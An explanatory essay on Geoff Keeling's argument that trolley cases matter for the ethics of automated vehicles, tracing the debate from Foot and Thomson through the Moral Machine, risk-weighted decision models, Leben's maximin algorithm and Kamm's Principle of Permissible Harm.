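# Keeling's "Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles"

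## How trolley cases entered the ethics of self-driving cars, 1967–2018

A trolley case is an imagined choice between two acts with known outcomes, where each act harms someone. Philosophers have argued over such cases since the 1960s, usually involving a runaway tram or trolley, and in the 2010s some began to replace the trolley with an automated vehicle (AV), a vehicle that drives itself. Geoff Keeling (2019) defends this use of trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. Keeling, then a philosopher at the University of Bristol, published the paper online in *Science and Engineering Ethics* on 4 March 2019, and it came out in print in February 2020. It concerns vehicles that never need human supervision, so no driver can take over when there is a hard choice to make.

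Keeling asks which values an AV's decision-making ought to reflect, which he calls the moral design problem. In a footnote, he says that the risks of the changeover to AVs and the question of who is responsible for the damage they cause deserve at least as much attention. He rejects four arguments for the view that trolley cases have "little or no relevance" to the moral design problem. The Not Going to Happen Argument is that AVs will never meet such dilemmas on real roads. The Moral Difference Argument is that real collisions differ morally from trolley cases, chiefly in that real collisions involve risk. The Impossible Deliberation Argument is that an AV could not act on answers to trolley cases, because those answers are explicit rules and AV software mostly learns its behaviour from data. The Wrong Question Argument is that the values in an AV should be a political compromise among the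 people affected, whatever morality itself requires.

### Foot's tram and Thomson's switch

Philippa Foot (1967) introduced the runaway tram as a side example in a paper on abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Its driver can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on the first and one man on the second. Most people say without hesitation that he should steer towards the one. Foot compared him with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing and executing an innocent man. This would also trade one life for five, but the idea appals most people. She drew the same contrast in medicine, where doctors may withhold a scarce drug from one patient to save five others but may not kill a man to get "spare parts" for people who need them. Later writers call the tram example Trolley Driver. The spare-parts example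 became Transplant, in which a surgeon could save five patients by cutting up a healthy visitor who has refused to give his organs.

The Catholic doctrine of double effect offers one explanation for the difference. It holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a death one merely foresees, but not a death one aims at. Foot had once found this convincing, but by 1967 she preferred to distinguish negative duties to refrain from injuring people from positive duties to bring them aid. Negative duties are generally stricter. The tram driver will injure someone whatever he does, so two negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. A doctor who kills for body parts breaks a negative duty to fulfil a positive one, so the larger number of people saved does not determine whether the killing is permissible. Distributing the scarce drug involves only positive duties, so the right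 choice again depends on the number of people affected.

Foot remarked that the death of the man on the narrow track would almost never be a certainty outside a thought experiment, since he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel. She set this uncertainty aside to see whether intention made a moral difference by itself. Half a century later, critics of applying trolley cases to self-driving cars objected that the cases leave out this uncertainty.

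In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson showed that Foot's explanation was incomplete. In her case Bystander at the Switch, the driver has fainted, and a passer-by can throw a switch that sends the trolley away from five people and into one. The bystander lets five die if he does nothing and kills one if he throws the switch. The surgeon faces the same choice, so if killing one is worse than letting five die, neither may act. But Thomson thought the bystander may turn the trolley. In her footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very large man off a bridge into its path, and everyone she asked said that this would be wrong.

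| Case | To save the five, the agent | If the agent refrains | Usual verdict on acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley Driver | steers into one person | he kills five | permissible |
| Transplant | cuts up one person | he lets five die | wrong |
| Bystander | diverts the trolley into one person | he lets five die | permissible |
| Footbridge | pushes one person into its path | he lets five die | wrong |

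Thomson's own proposal had two parts. The bystander redirects an existing threat from five people to one, and turning a trolley does not in itself infringe anyone's rights, whereas pushing a man off a bridge does. She found it unclear why morality should make an exception for redirecting threats, and Lillehammer records in *The Trolley Problem*, a 2023 essay collection, that she later changed her mind about the bystander. The philosophers who applied these examples to cars therefore had fairly stable verdicts to work from but no agreed explanation of them.

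Lillehammer also distinguishes trolley cases from the trolley problem, which newspapers and some philosophers conflate. A trolley case is a single dilemma. The trolley problem, as most specialists use the phrase, is to explain why most people judge two cases differently when the same number of people die in each. Despite his title, Keeling mostly writes about cases. In the AV version, as he defines it, the vehicle must choose between two actions with known outcomes, each of which distributes benefits and burdens over at least two parties whose interests cannot all be met. Asking what the car should do in one such case gives, at best, a verdict on that case, but comparing cases can show which feature of the acts explains the verdicts, and this is the use that Keeling thinks could help car designers.

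### From trams to cars

The first self-driving vehicle in this literature was probably an ambulance. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, traces it to a 1996 book by Frances Kamm, a leading writer on trolley cases. Kamm imagined that someone had to program the ambulance in advance either always to put speed first, even if that meant hitting pedestrians, or never to do so. In 2009 Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen suggested that driverless trains might create real trolley cases.

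The engineer Noah Goodall was early to write about the ethics of car crashes. His *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014) started from the premise that AVs will sometimes crash even when every sensor and algorithm works perfectly. Almost any aircraft collision is a catastrophe, and a train can only speed up or slow down along its track, but a car can predict several ways of crashing and choose among them. Goodall concluded that some of those choices have a moral component that nobody yet knew how to encode in software. In one example that Keeling adapts from him, an AV is on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus swerves into its lane. The AV can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. In a companion chapter, *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, Goodall argued that accepting and sharing out risk is an ethical decision even in simple manoeuvres,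 and by 2016 he was urging the field to move away from trolley problems and towards risk management.

The philosopher Patrick Lin explicitly linked self-driving cars to the trolley problem in a 2015 chapter that Nyholm quotes. Lin called the problem one of the most iconic thought experiments in ethics and wrote that it "may now occur in the real world". Newspapers took up the idea that year. Nyholm observes that most philosophers who drew the comparison did so quickly and without developing it, and that their crash examples usually resembled the classic cases only loosely.

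Meanwhile, psychologists and behavioural economists began to survey the public. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran six online surveys in 2015 and published the results in Science in 2016 as *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (reprinted with annotations in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*). They recruited 1,928 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. In the first survey, 76% judged it more moral for an AV to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and averaged 23% when the sacrifice would save only one.

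Respondents were less willing to buy such a car. When they pictured themselves riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimises casualties was 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that protects its passengers whatever the harm to others. Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma, because people wanted others to drive the casualty-minimising car but preferred to ride in the protective one themselves. Respondents also disliked regulation, the standard remedy for free-riding. Their median likelihood of buying an AV was 59 if the government did not regulate this and 21 if it required cars to minimise casualties. The researchers feared that such a rule could cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the adoption of safer vehicles. These were stated intentions about a product not yet on sale, and the researchers warned that opinion might shift.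 The surveys are better evidence that a gap exists between what people endorse and what they want for themselves than of how large it would be in actual purchases.

### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 the same group opened a website, the Moral Machine, to ask people worldwide similar questions. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Visitors saw pictures of an unavoidable crash and clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one picture the car's brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal; if it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

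Each session had 13 dilemmas. Each dilemma was a choice between two groups of one to five characters, drawn from a set of 20 that included a baby in a stroller, an executive, a homeless person and a dog. One dilemma per session was completely random. The other twelve tested sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number, with two dilemmas for each. The software also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. With about 26 million possible combinations, hardly anyone saw the same dilemma twice, and the researchers could estimate the weight of each feature averaged over all the others.

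Awad and colleagues expressed the weight of each preference as a difference in probability. For age the difference was 0.49, meaning that young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Since every dilemma spares one group and kills the other, respondents chose the young about three times in four. Only the preferences for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer were stronger. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, rank these first and second, though Awad and colleagues charted both without printing a figure for either. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for leaving the car on its course were weak and ranked last.

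Countries differed in the strength of these preferences. A statistical analysis grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern combines Latin America with France and some territories with French ties. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern, where the preference for humans over pets was weaker. Respondents in countries with greater economic inequality distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low status, which is a reason against building the average answer into a car.

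The participants chose to visit the site, and most of those who completed its demographic survey were men, college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match census data, the effects kept the same direction and order, except for the small one concerning passengers and pedestrians. Demographic reweighting cannot correct for whatever drew people to the site. The scenarios also assumed certainty about who the characters were and who would die, which Awad and colleagues admitted was "technologically unrealistic".

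Awad and colleagues wrote that the three strongest preferences could serve as "building blocks" for discussion, even if governments rejected them in the end, but that policymakers should not take the data as the final word on what societies want. They pointed out that the preference for sparing the young conflicts with guidelines from a German ethics commission, which in 2017 ruled out any distinction by age. In the accepted manuscript, they also hoped that governments would go on to hold "inclusive public consultations". Their case for asking the public was largely practical. Even if ethicists agreed on how an AV should handle a dilemma, citizens who found the answer repugnant would refuse to use the cars, and the lives that safer vehicles could save would be lost.

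In a 2020 reply, the philosopher John Harris called the work "useless" and, in a passage quoted by Savulescu and colleagues, described the idea that individual preferences might settle who lives and who dies as "outrageous in the extreme". Nyholm finds two objections in the reply. The first is that a society should settle questions of life and death by slow moral and legal deliberation, not by gut reactions to cartoons. The second is that no machine should pick out people to die. The first objection is unfair to the researchers, who said that policymakers need not follow their data, though they invited it by also writing of machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences". The second would count equally against a rule from philosophers. Savulescu and colleagues take a middle position that seems more sensible than either extreme. They argue that public attitudes should inform deliberation,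 with more weight where reasonable people disagree, but that some preferences, such as one for saving members of one's own ethnic group, should count for nothing however many people share them.

Keeling does not cite the Moral Machine experiment, although it had appeared more than four months before his paper. He does cite the 2016 surveys, for an example of an AV that must kill either five pedestrians or its passenger. He defends using trolley cases to test claims about what makes an act right or wrong, not to poll people's preferences. A majority preference for sparing the young would not by itself show that age matters morally.

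### How much the critics claimed

Some writers did hold a view as strong as the one Keeling attacks. *The folly of trolleys*, published by the American think tank Brookings, describes the arrival of the trolley problem as "more like a death knell" for serious moral debate about driverless vehicles. But the philosophers Keeling mainly argues with were more careful. In 2016, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids resisted a very strong analogy between trolley cases and the programming of cars for accidents, which leaves room for a weaker one. Johannes Himmelreich, whose 2018 paper supplies much of the material for Keeling's four arguments, still granted trolley cases an important place. Nyholm has since written that the comparison is almost certain to be useful, if only because working out where it fails shows what matters in real crashes. Keeling could therefore be right that trolley cases have some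 relevance to the moral design problem without refuting any of these three philosophers on how relevant they are.

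## Do the dilemmas have to happen, and does risk change them?

The Not Going to Happen Argument, as Keeling sets it out, has two premises. The first is that trolley cases bear on what morality requires when somebody is bound to suffer harm and the agent must choose who. The second is that AVs will never face such a choice. The conclusion is that trolley cases are irrelevant to the moral design problem. Earlier defenders of trolley cases usually replied with a crash that could plausibly happen, such as a bus swerving into an AV's lane on a bridge. Keeling does not rely on that reply, because by 2018 the critics had a serious engineering argument against it.

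### Can a car be out of options and still in control?

The engineering argument is different from the claim that such crashes are rare. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, rejects the appeal to rarity because rare situations are certain to occur eventually, and engineers must program the car to do something in them. He attributes the appeal to Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*. This is a little unfair, because Goodall mostly reports it as an argument critics make and worries that they use it to dismiss the ethics of AVs altogether.

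Himmelreich himself doubts that the two conditions of a trolley case are often consistent for a real car. The crash must be unavoidable, and the car must still be able to choose who suffers. If the car's systems have failed, a crash may be unavoidable, but failures tend to come together, so the car probably cannot steer either. If the car is working and a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of it, at low speed it has time to choose between hitting the pedestrian and hitting a wall. But the wall would only injure the passenger, whereas the car might kill the pedestrian. The choice is then partly about how much harm to do and partly about who should bear it, so a verdict on the case does not isolate either question. At high speed either collision would kill, but a car going fast enough to make the passenger's death certain is probably going too fast to steer clear of the pedestrian.

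Himmelreich says only that the assumptions "might" be inconsistent, and that whether they are depends on facts he cannot settle. His argument also depends on the choice being between a pedestrian and a passenger. In one of Patrick Lin's examples, the car must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an eighty-year-old woman. Pedestrians often die at speeds that people inside a car survive, so the car could threaten the girl and the woman with equal harm while still moving slowly enough to steer.

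Davnall's argument in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019), published four weeks after Keeling's paper, also covers this case. Braking and steering both depend on the tyres' limited grip. A car that swerves must therefore either brake less, and hit whatever it hits at a higher speed, or exceed the limit and skid. Other people cannot predict where a skidding car will go, and it may spin and take the impact on its side. At 30 mph, by figures she quotes, a driver has a 25% chance of dying in a side impact and a 3% chance in a frontal one. She concludes that braking in a straight line is always the least risky option.

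Davnall's "always" applies only where no other road vehicle is involved. She admits that an oncoming truck is a much harder case, because even a stopped car would be hit with terrible force, and mounting the kerb might be safer. Her solution also does not cover the bus on the bridge. In the cases it does cover, the physics shows that swerving adds risk, but not that the added risk outweighs the difference between ten people ahead and one at the side. Here Davnall relies on what the car cannot detect or predict. Its sensors may miss people standing behind others, a crowd may scatter, and young athletes may survive a blow that would kill one frail person. These are good reasons for a general policy of braking, at least with the sensors of 2019. But the policy answers the moral design problem instead of avoiding it, and Davnall defends it partly on moral grounds, for example that a drunk pedestrian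 has no less right to life than a sober one.

### The missing premise

Keeling grants, for the sake of argument, that no AV will ever meet a trolley case. The conclusion still does not follow without a further premise, that a type of case is relevant to the moral design problem only if AVs will meet it on the road. He thinks this premise is false and compares it with a mistake about physics. The ideal gas law is

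PV = nRT

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas in moles, R a constant and T the absolute temperature. The law describes a gas of randomly moving particles that take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law predicts well how a change in one property of many real gases will affect the others. Keeling thinks trolley cases can do similar work in ethics. An act is permissible, required or wrong because of certain other properties it has, the morally relevant ones, and a simplified case makes it easier to see what difference each of them makes.

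The comparison refutes the missing premise, which is enough to defeat the argument as Keeling states it. It gives weaker support to his positive view that findings about trolley cases carry over to real crashes. Physicists can measure real gases to find where the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate, for instance at very high pressure, but a judgement about whether a crash is permissible can only be checked against another moral judgement, and some philosophers doubt that such judgements are reliable. Keeling puts the burden of proof on the critics by assuming that a property matters in real crashes as it does in ideal ones unless there is good reason to think the relation is "radically different". Himmelreich might accept much of this, since he says that his worry about consistency does not affect the theoretical benefits of trolley cases.

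### The motorcyclist

Keeling's demonstration is a reply to Julian de Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, who wrote in their 2019 paper *Doubting driverless dilemmas* that the "main safety goal" of any driver, human or machine, is to avoid harm, and that thinking about trolley dilemmas is very unlikely to make AVs better at this. Keeling accepts the point about engineering, but finds the criticism "like criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver", because trolley cases can test whether avoiding harm is the right goal. He takes them to mean that only the harm an AV's act causes affects whether it is permissible. If that were true, the surgeon in Transplant would have to cut up one patient to save five.

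Keeling offers another case for readers who find surgery too remote from traffic. A motorcyclist is skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If the AV brakes, he will slide into the pedestrians and kill them. If it accelerates into him, it will kill him but deflect the skid, leaving the pedestrians unharmed. A rule of least harm requires the AV to ram him. Keeling thinks this demands too much and that the AV is permitted to brake, because ramming would kill the motorcyclist, whereas braking would merely let the pedestrians die.

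The case works against anyone who holds that an AV must always minimise harm, but de Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez probably do not hold this view. An AV's main goal need not be its only one, and a safety goal is not a complete theory of how an AV may drive. A hospital whose main goal is to save lives can still refuse to kill a visitor for his organs. "Avoid harm" may also mean "avoid doing harm", in which case a car that brakes has met the goal.

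Goodall applies the same method to a more specific strategy, always maximising overall safety. If a car with this strategy had to hit either a motorcyclist with a helmet or one without, it would always hit the one with the helmet, because he is more likely to survive. Many people would find that unfair. Goodall recommends using trolley cases to check for problems like this.

Keeling's motorcyclist case is less useful for showing that the difference between doing and allowing harm explains the verdict. The AV that rams the motorcyclist also uses him, since it hits him to deflect him, and it deliberately speeds up towards a person. Either feature might explain why ramming seems so bad. Finding out would require a pair of cases that differ in only one respect.

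### Does a factor matter equally everywhere?

James Rachels constructed such a pair of cases in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objected to the inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, the inference assumes that a factor which matters at all must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan thought this assumption depends on another, that the moral status of an act is the sum of separate contributions from its features. But factors might combine by multiplication or in some other way, so that one has a large effect in some settings and none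 in others. The same form of inference can also lead to a contradiction. If killing seemed far worse than letting die in another well-matched pair, the inference would prove both that killing is worse and that it is not.

Keeling's negative use of trolley cases survives this objection. However the factors combine, a single counterexample refutes the theory that harm is all that ever matters. His positive use is more vulnerable. The difference between killing and letting die might matter a great deal when a surgeon interferes with a healthy visitor but little on the road. In some crashes the difference may not arise, because a car that must hit one of two pedestrians is like Foot's tram driver, who kills somebody whichever way he steers.

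Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, defends the idea that values add up, but in a way that gives Keeling little help. He argues that contrast arguments like Rachels's rely on a "naive" form of additivity, which counts overlapping parts of a situation twice and so absurdly implies that everything has a value of zero. A more careful form avoids this result but allows almost any ranking of whole situations, including Kant's view that it is better for a virtuous person to be happy and for a vicious one to be unhappy. On that view, happiness makes one situation better and another worse, which is the sort of interaction Kagan had in mind.

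In a later paper, *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling notes that an additive model of reasons supports the use of contrast cases, then argues that the model fails. One ought to do some acts only if two reasons are both present, and others if either reason is present. In the model, each reason counts in favour when it is present and equally against when it is absent. Both patterns then require the two reasons to have equal weight, so the total is zero when only one is present. If a total of zero is enough to justify the act, the model cannot represent the cases that need both reasons. If zero is not enough, it cannot represent the cases that need only one. Anyone who accepts this argument needs another justification for applying a verdict about Transplant to a road crash.

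### What risk adds

The Moral Difference Argument comes mainly from Nyholm and Smids (2016), *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*. In their example, a heavy truck suddenly leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car, and the collision would kill the car's five passengers. The car can swerve onto the pavement, but it would then kill an elderly pedestrian.

This looks like a trolley case, but Nyholm and Smids find three important differences between trolley cases and the programming of cars:

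- **The decision.** The person at the switch decides alone and on the spot, from a few given facts. Engineers, lawyers, citizens and others must decide together, well in advance, how a car should respond, and they may take into account anything they think relevant.
- **Responsibility.** Trolley cases set aside who is morally and legally responsible for the danger. Those who put cars on the road cannot.
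- **Risk.** The outcomes in a trolley case are certain. The car does not know how heavy the truck's load is, how slippery the road is or whether the truck driver will brake half a second before impact. The passengers' chances depend on their age, health and seat belts, and the pedestrian may step out of the way.

They conclude that the trolley literature is not the best place to look for guidance on programming cars, and perhaps not even a particularly good one.

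Keeling first considers the objection that trolley cases leave out things that matter in real crashes, such as who caused the danger or whether a manufacturer owes its passengers special protection. He replies that no set of imagined cases could give the whole answer, and that a property does not become less relevant because others are relevant too, since it is "either morally relevant or it is not". But Kagan's objection applies here as well. A pedestrian's responsibility for the danger might affect how much it matters that the car would kill him, so a case that omits responsibility could give killing the wrong weight.

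Keeling thinks the objection from risk is stronger, and he answers it with the standard model of decision under risk. The car considers several possible worlds, say one in which a pedestrian steps into the road and one in which she does not, and assigns a probability to each. Every act has an outcome in every world, and a utility function gives each outcome a number for its moral value. The best-known rule tells the car to choose the act with the highest expected utility:

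EU(a) = cr(ω₁) × u(a, ω₁) + cr(ω₂) × u(a, ω₂) + … + cr(ωₙ) × u(a, ωₙ)

Here a is an act, ω₁ to ωₙ are the possible worlds, cr(ω) is the car's degree of belief that ω is the actual world, and u(a, ω) is the value of the outcome if the car does a in that world. Keeling defines outcomes broadly, so a death that the car causes can have a lower value than one it merely allows. In a trolley case the car knows which world is actual, so the sum reduces to a single value of u. Trolley cases therefore help only to show which properties should affect the utilities. Risk raises the further problem of how to weigh utilities across worlds, but calculating an expected utility still requires first deciding what has utility.

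A Google patent that Goodall discusses supports him on this. It describes a car that might change lanes to see past a stopped truck. The car multiplies the probability of each bad event by a magnitude, which is 20,000 for a collision with an oncoming vehicle and 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian. The figures are only examples, but any such system needs magnitudes, and data on probabilities can't supply them. Weighting hitting a pedestrian five times as heavily as hitting an oncoming vehicle is partly a moral judgement.

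### How much worse is killing?

Trolley verdicts are much more useful for ranking outcomes than for finding such ratios. A simplified version of the truck case, with invented numbers, illustrates this. If the car stays in its lane, its five passengers die. Swerving saves all five but kills the pedestrian with probability p. Suppose each death the car allows counts as a loss of 1, and killing one person is k times as bad as letting one die. Staying then has a loss of 5 and swerving has an expected loss of pk, so swerving is wrong if pk is greater than 5.

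| Chance that the pedestrian dies | Expected loss from swerving | Swerving is wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the trolley case) | k | k is over 5 |
| 10% | 0.1k | k is over 50 |
| 1% | 0.01k | k is over 500 |

Someone who judges the swerve wrong in the trolley case has shown only that k is over 5. A designer can learn from this verdict that killing matters more than letting die, but not how much more. Two people who set k at 20 and 200 would both judge that swerve wrong. If the swerve had only a 10% chance of killing, the first would expect a loss of 2 from swerving and would swerve, while the second would expect a loss of 20 and would stay. Nyholm and Smids suggest that many people would accept a 1% risk to the pedestrian to save five, even if they would reject a certain killing. In this model, people who make both judgements have a k between 5 and 500.

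Keeling could answer that further trolley cases would narrow the range. If killing one person is wrong to save 49 but permissible to save 51, then k is about 50, and the model can be applied at every level of risk. But few people have a firm view on where that line falls. Keeling would also have to assume that a tenth of the risk is a tenth as bad, and Goodall gives a reason to doubt this. People rescue trapped miners without first consulting the value of a statistical life, which is the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. He suggests that the value of a life should rise more steeply than the probability of death. If the loss rose with the square of the probability, for example, a 10% risk would make the swerve wrong only if k were over 500. Trolley cases cannot help us choose between these rules, because death is certain in them, and both rules give the same loss when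 the probability is 1.

Some people think it is wrong to kill an innocent person however many others it would save, and no finite k represents their view. An infinite k would forbid the swerve at any risk above zero, and would also forbid ordinary driving, since every trip carries some chance of killing somebody. An absolute ban on killing therefore needs a separate rule for small risks, such as a probability below which the ban does not apply. Even that rule is awkward for a fleet of cars, because a manoeuvre with a one in 100,000 chance of killing someone might fall below the limit, but a million such manoeuvres would kill about ten people. Himmelreich cites work by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith on absolutist theories and uncertainty, and quotes Barbara Fried's verdict that of all the principles to emerge from trolley problems, "none can handle the problem of garden-variety risk". Fried's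 verdict is too harsh on a theory with a finite k, which can handle risk once k is given a value.

Davnall denies that one can settle the value of outcomes first and deal with risk afterwards, the order that the philosopher Derek Parfit recommended and Keeling's model follows. She borrows Fried's example of a city considering a new stadium, whose construction carries a small risk of killing workers. The city has to decide how much to spend on safety, but starting with outcomes makes the question seem to be whether it may exchange a few lives for a lot of sport.

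The expected utility model can handle the stadium case, because it can weigh a small chance of death against a large chance of enjoyment. Nyholm and Smids raise a possibility that is harder for Keeling to handle, which is that exposing someone to danger may be wrong even if no harm results. He could include this wrong in the utilities, since his outcomes cover facts about the kind of act the car performed. But he also says that the utility function should track the same properties with and without risk. That is not true if a near miss can wrong a pedestrian, because trolley cases have no near misses.

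## Can a car use the answers, and is morality the right place to look?

According to the Impossible Deliberation Argument, a car's software could not use what trolley cases teach us, even if they do show which features of an act matter morally. Himmelreich distinguishes top-down design, in which engineers write explicit rules that control what the car does, from bottom-up design, in which the system learns its behaviour from data, for example with a neural network. It may be hard to explain why a bottom-up system makes a particular choice. Verdicts on trolley cases take the form of rules, so they fit top-down design. But many engineers were training neural networks by 2018, and Himmelreich saw "a risk of a discontinuity" between their work and that of ethicists.

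He also argued that the choice between the two designs raises moral questions of its own, a point Keeling does not answer. For instance, engineers can change an explicit rule at any time, so someone has to decide whether passengers should have a say in it. A verdict on who should be hit in a crash does not help with that decision.

### Leben's algorithm

The argument is most damaging to collision optimisation algorithms, rules that take a description of an unavoidable crash and return the acts the car may perform. Keeling's example comes from Derek Leben's *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The American philosopher John Rawls had asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would have in it. Leben asks which act the people in a crash would agree to if none of them knew which person he or she was. Like Rawls, he assumes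 that they would make the worst position as good as possible, a rule known as maximin. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each act, then chooses the act a with the largest value of

min(p₁(a), p₂(a), …, pₙ(a))

where pᵢ(a) is the probability that person i survives if the car does a. If two acts tie, the car compares the next-lowest probabilities. An invented crash with two people shows how the rule works:

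| Act | First person's chance | Second person's chance | Lowest chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Stay in lane | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The rule tells the car to stay in its lane, although swerving would save more people on average. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) compares the proposal with several rivals. One maximises the overall survival rate, so it would tell the car to swerve here. A "Randian" rule, which prioritises the car's occupant, would also tell it to swerve if the first person were the occupant.

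Maximin can lead to far more deaths in a larger crash. Suppose swerving gave nine people each a 0.9 chance of survival and a tenth person a 0.01 chance, while staying gave all ten a 0.02 chance. The car would stay, and the expected number of survivors would be 0.2 instead of 8.11.

Keeling had already rejected the rule on moral grounds in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). Survival is one of what Rawls called primary goods, the things anyone would want whatever their other aims, but Keeling finds it less obvious that a probability of survival is one too. In the 2019 paper he adds two practical objections. It may be uncertain how many people are involved, which makes each person's chances uncertain. The algorithm also needs top-down design, which he presumes conflicts with engineering practice. He therefore accepts the Impossible Deliberation Argument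 as "a decisive objection" to using trolley cases in this way.

This concedes too much, because Leben's rule already works with estimates, and a car could estimate the number of people too. A rule also doesn't have to run inside the car to affect how it drives. Engineers could score a neural network's choices by the maximin rule during training, and the network would learn to approximate the rule. The ten-person crash is a better reason to reject the algorithm than either practical objection.

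### Rules and learning in the same car

The contrast between top-down and bottom-up design was also too sharp as a description of real vehicles. The Google patent that Goodall discussed is top-down in that it sets fixed penalties for different kinds of collision. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* that the car's perception system detected her about six seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. As a result, the separate modules for prediction and planning never produced a reasonable way to avoid her. When a car's software has separate parts, engineers can train one part on data and write rules for another.

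Chen and colleagues also discuss a purer form of bottom-up design, in which neural networks with billions of parameters make the driving decisions. A learned system alone provides only statistical evidence that it is safe, but they also describe explicit rules for checking safety. The best known come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua published in 2017. One of its rules sets the gap a car must keep so that it can stop in time if the car in front brakes hard. The model is meant to guarantee that a car's own planning never creates a dangerous situation, provided that other road users behave as assumed.

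In 2026, "top-down" and "bottom-up" are better labels for parts of a driving system than for whole cars. Companies keep much of their software secret, so a survey of published research is weak evidence of how commercial fleets combine the two approaches. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety shows that engineers can constrain a learned driving system with explicit rules, which weakens the Impossible Deliberation Argument. But its rules are for staying out of danger, not for choosing whom to hit, so it doesn't show that anyone has programmed an answer to a trolley case.

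### A standard for judging what the car does

Keeling's own reply applies however engineers build the software. He borrows a distinction from utilitarian ethics between a decision procedure (a method for choosing acts) and a criterion of rightness (an account of what makes acts right). A utilitarian can believe that acts are right because they promote well-being and still advise people not to calculate well-being before they act, since they might do more good by being grateful and kind. Similarly, an account of what makes a car's acts right need not be a set of instructions for the car. Keeling wants the account to inform value-sensitive design, a process in which engineers, philosophers and other stakeholders examine the moral effects of technical choices.

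Himmelreich gives a good example of why learned systems need such a standard, though he uses it for another purpose. A network trained on human drivers would copy their habits, and studies have found that drivers are less willing to yield to some pedestrians than to others, depending on age, race and income. The data cannot show which of these habits a car should keep, so engineers need a view about which differences between pedestrians matter morally.

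Keeling uses Frances Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm, which he quotes in Shelly Kagan's summary, as an example of what philosophers could contribute. Under this principle, killing one person may be justified if the event that kills him is itself the saving of a larger number, but not if it is merely a means to saving them. In the Bystander case, turning the trolley away is itself what saves the five, and the one person dies as a result. In the footbridge case, the trolley hitting the man is only a means of stopping it.

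Keeling does not say how engineers would use the principle, which is typical of the field. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, cites a 2023 review which found that most publications on ethical theories for self-driving cars did not mention technical implementation. Hölzer's article discusses a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who write that "Regulation needs to talk to code." He complains that they only hint at how.

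An engineer might begin by asking whether the manoeuvre would still save the larger group if the person it kills were not there. A simulator could test this by running the same crash with and without that person. The test gives the right answers for the Bystander and footbridge cases, but it fails on Paulo and Kirchmair's Microcar case, as Hölzer describes it. In this case, the brakes of an empty self-driving car fail, and it is about to hit five pedestrians. The only way to stop it is to send a small self-driving car into its path, which would kill the small car's one passenger.

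| Case | Would the plan save the five without the person it kills? | Kamm's principle |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Yes | Permits it |
| Footbridge | No | Forbids it |
| Microcar | Yes | Forbids it |

The microcar would block the runaway car just as well with nobody inside. But the collision that kills the passenger is a means of stopping that car, so the principle, as Kagan summarizes it, forbids the collision. Paulo and Kirchmair also judge it wrong. Engineers who wanted to apply the principle would therefore need to model which events cause which, as well as count who survives. The principle would also forbid ramming Keeling's skidding motorcyclist, because the impact would be a means of saving the crowd.

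A harder problem is that the principle applies to one act at a time, while a design team has to choose between whole systems. Suppose one trained system breaks the principle in two of every thousand simulated crashes, and another never breaks it but lets ten more people die. A utilitarian criterion ranks the two systems by their results alone. Kamm's principle identifies the violations but gives no way to decide how many deaths are worth accepting to avoid them. So the distinction Keeling takes from utilitarianism is less useful for the kind of principle he wants to apply it to. Trolley cases could still help a team see how the two systems differ morally.

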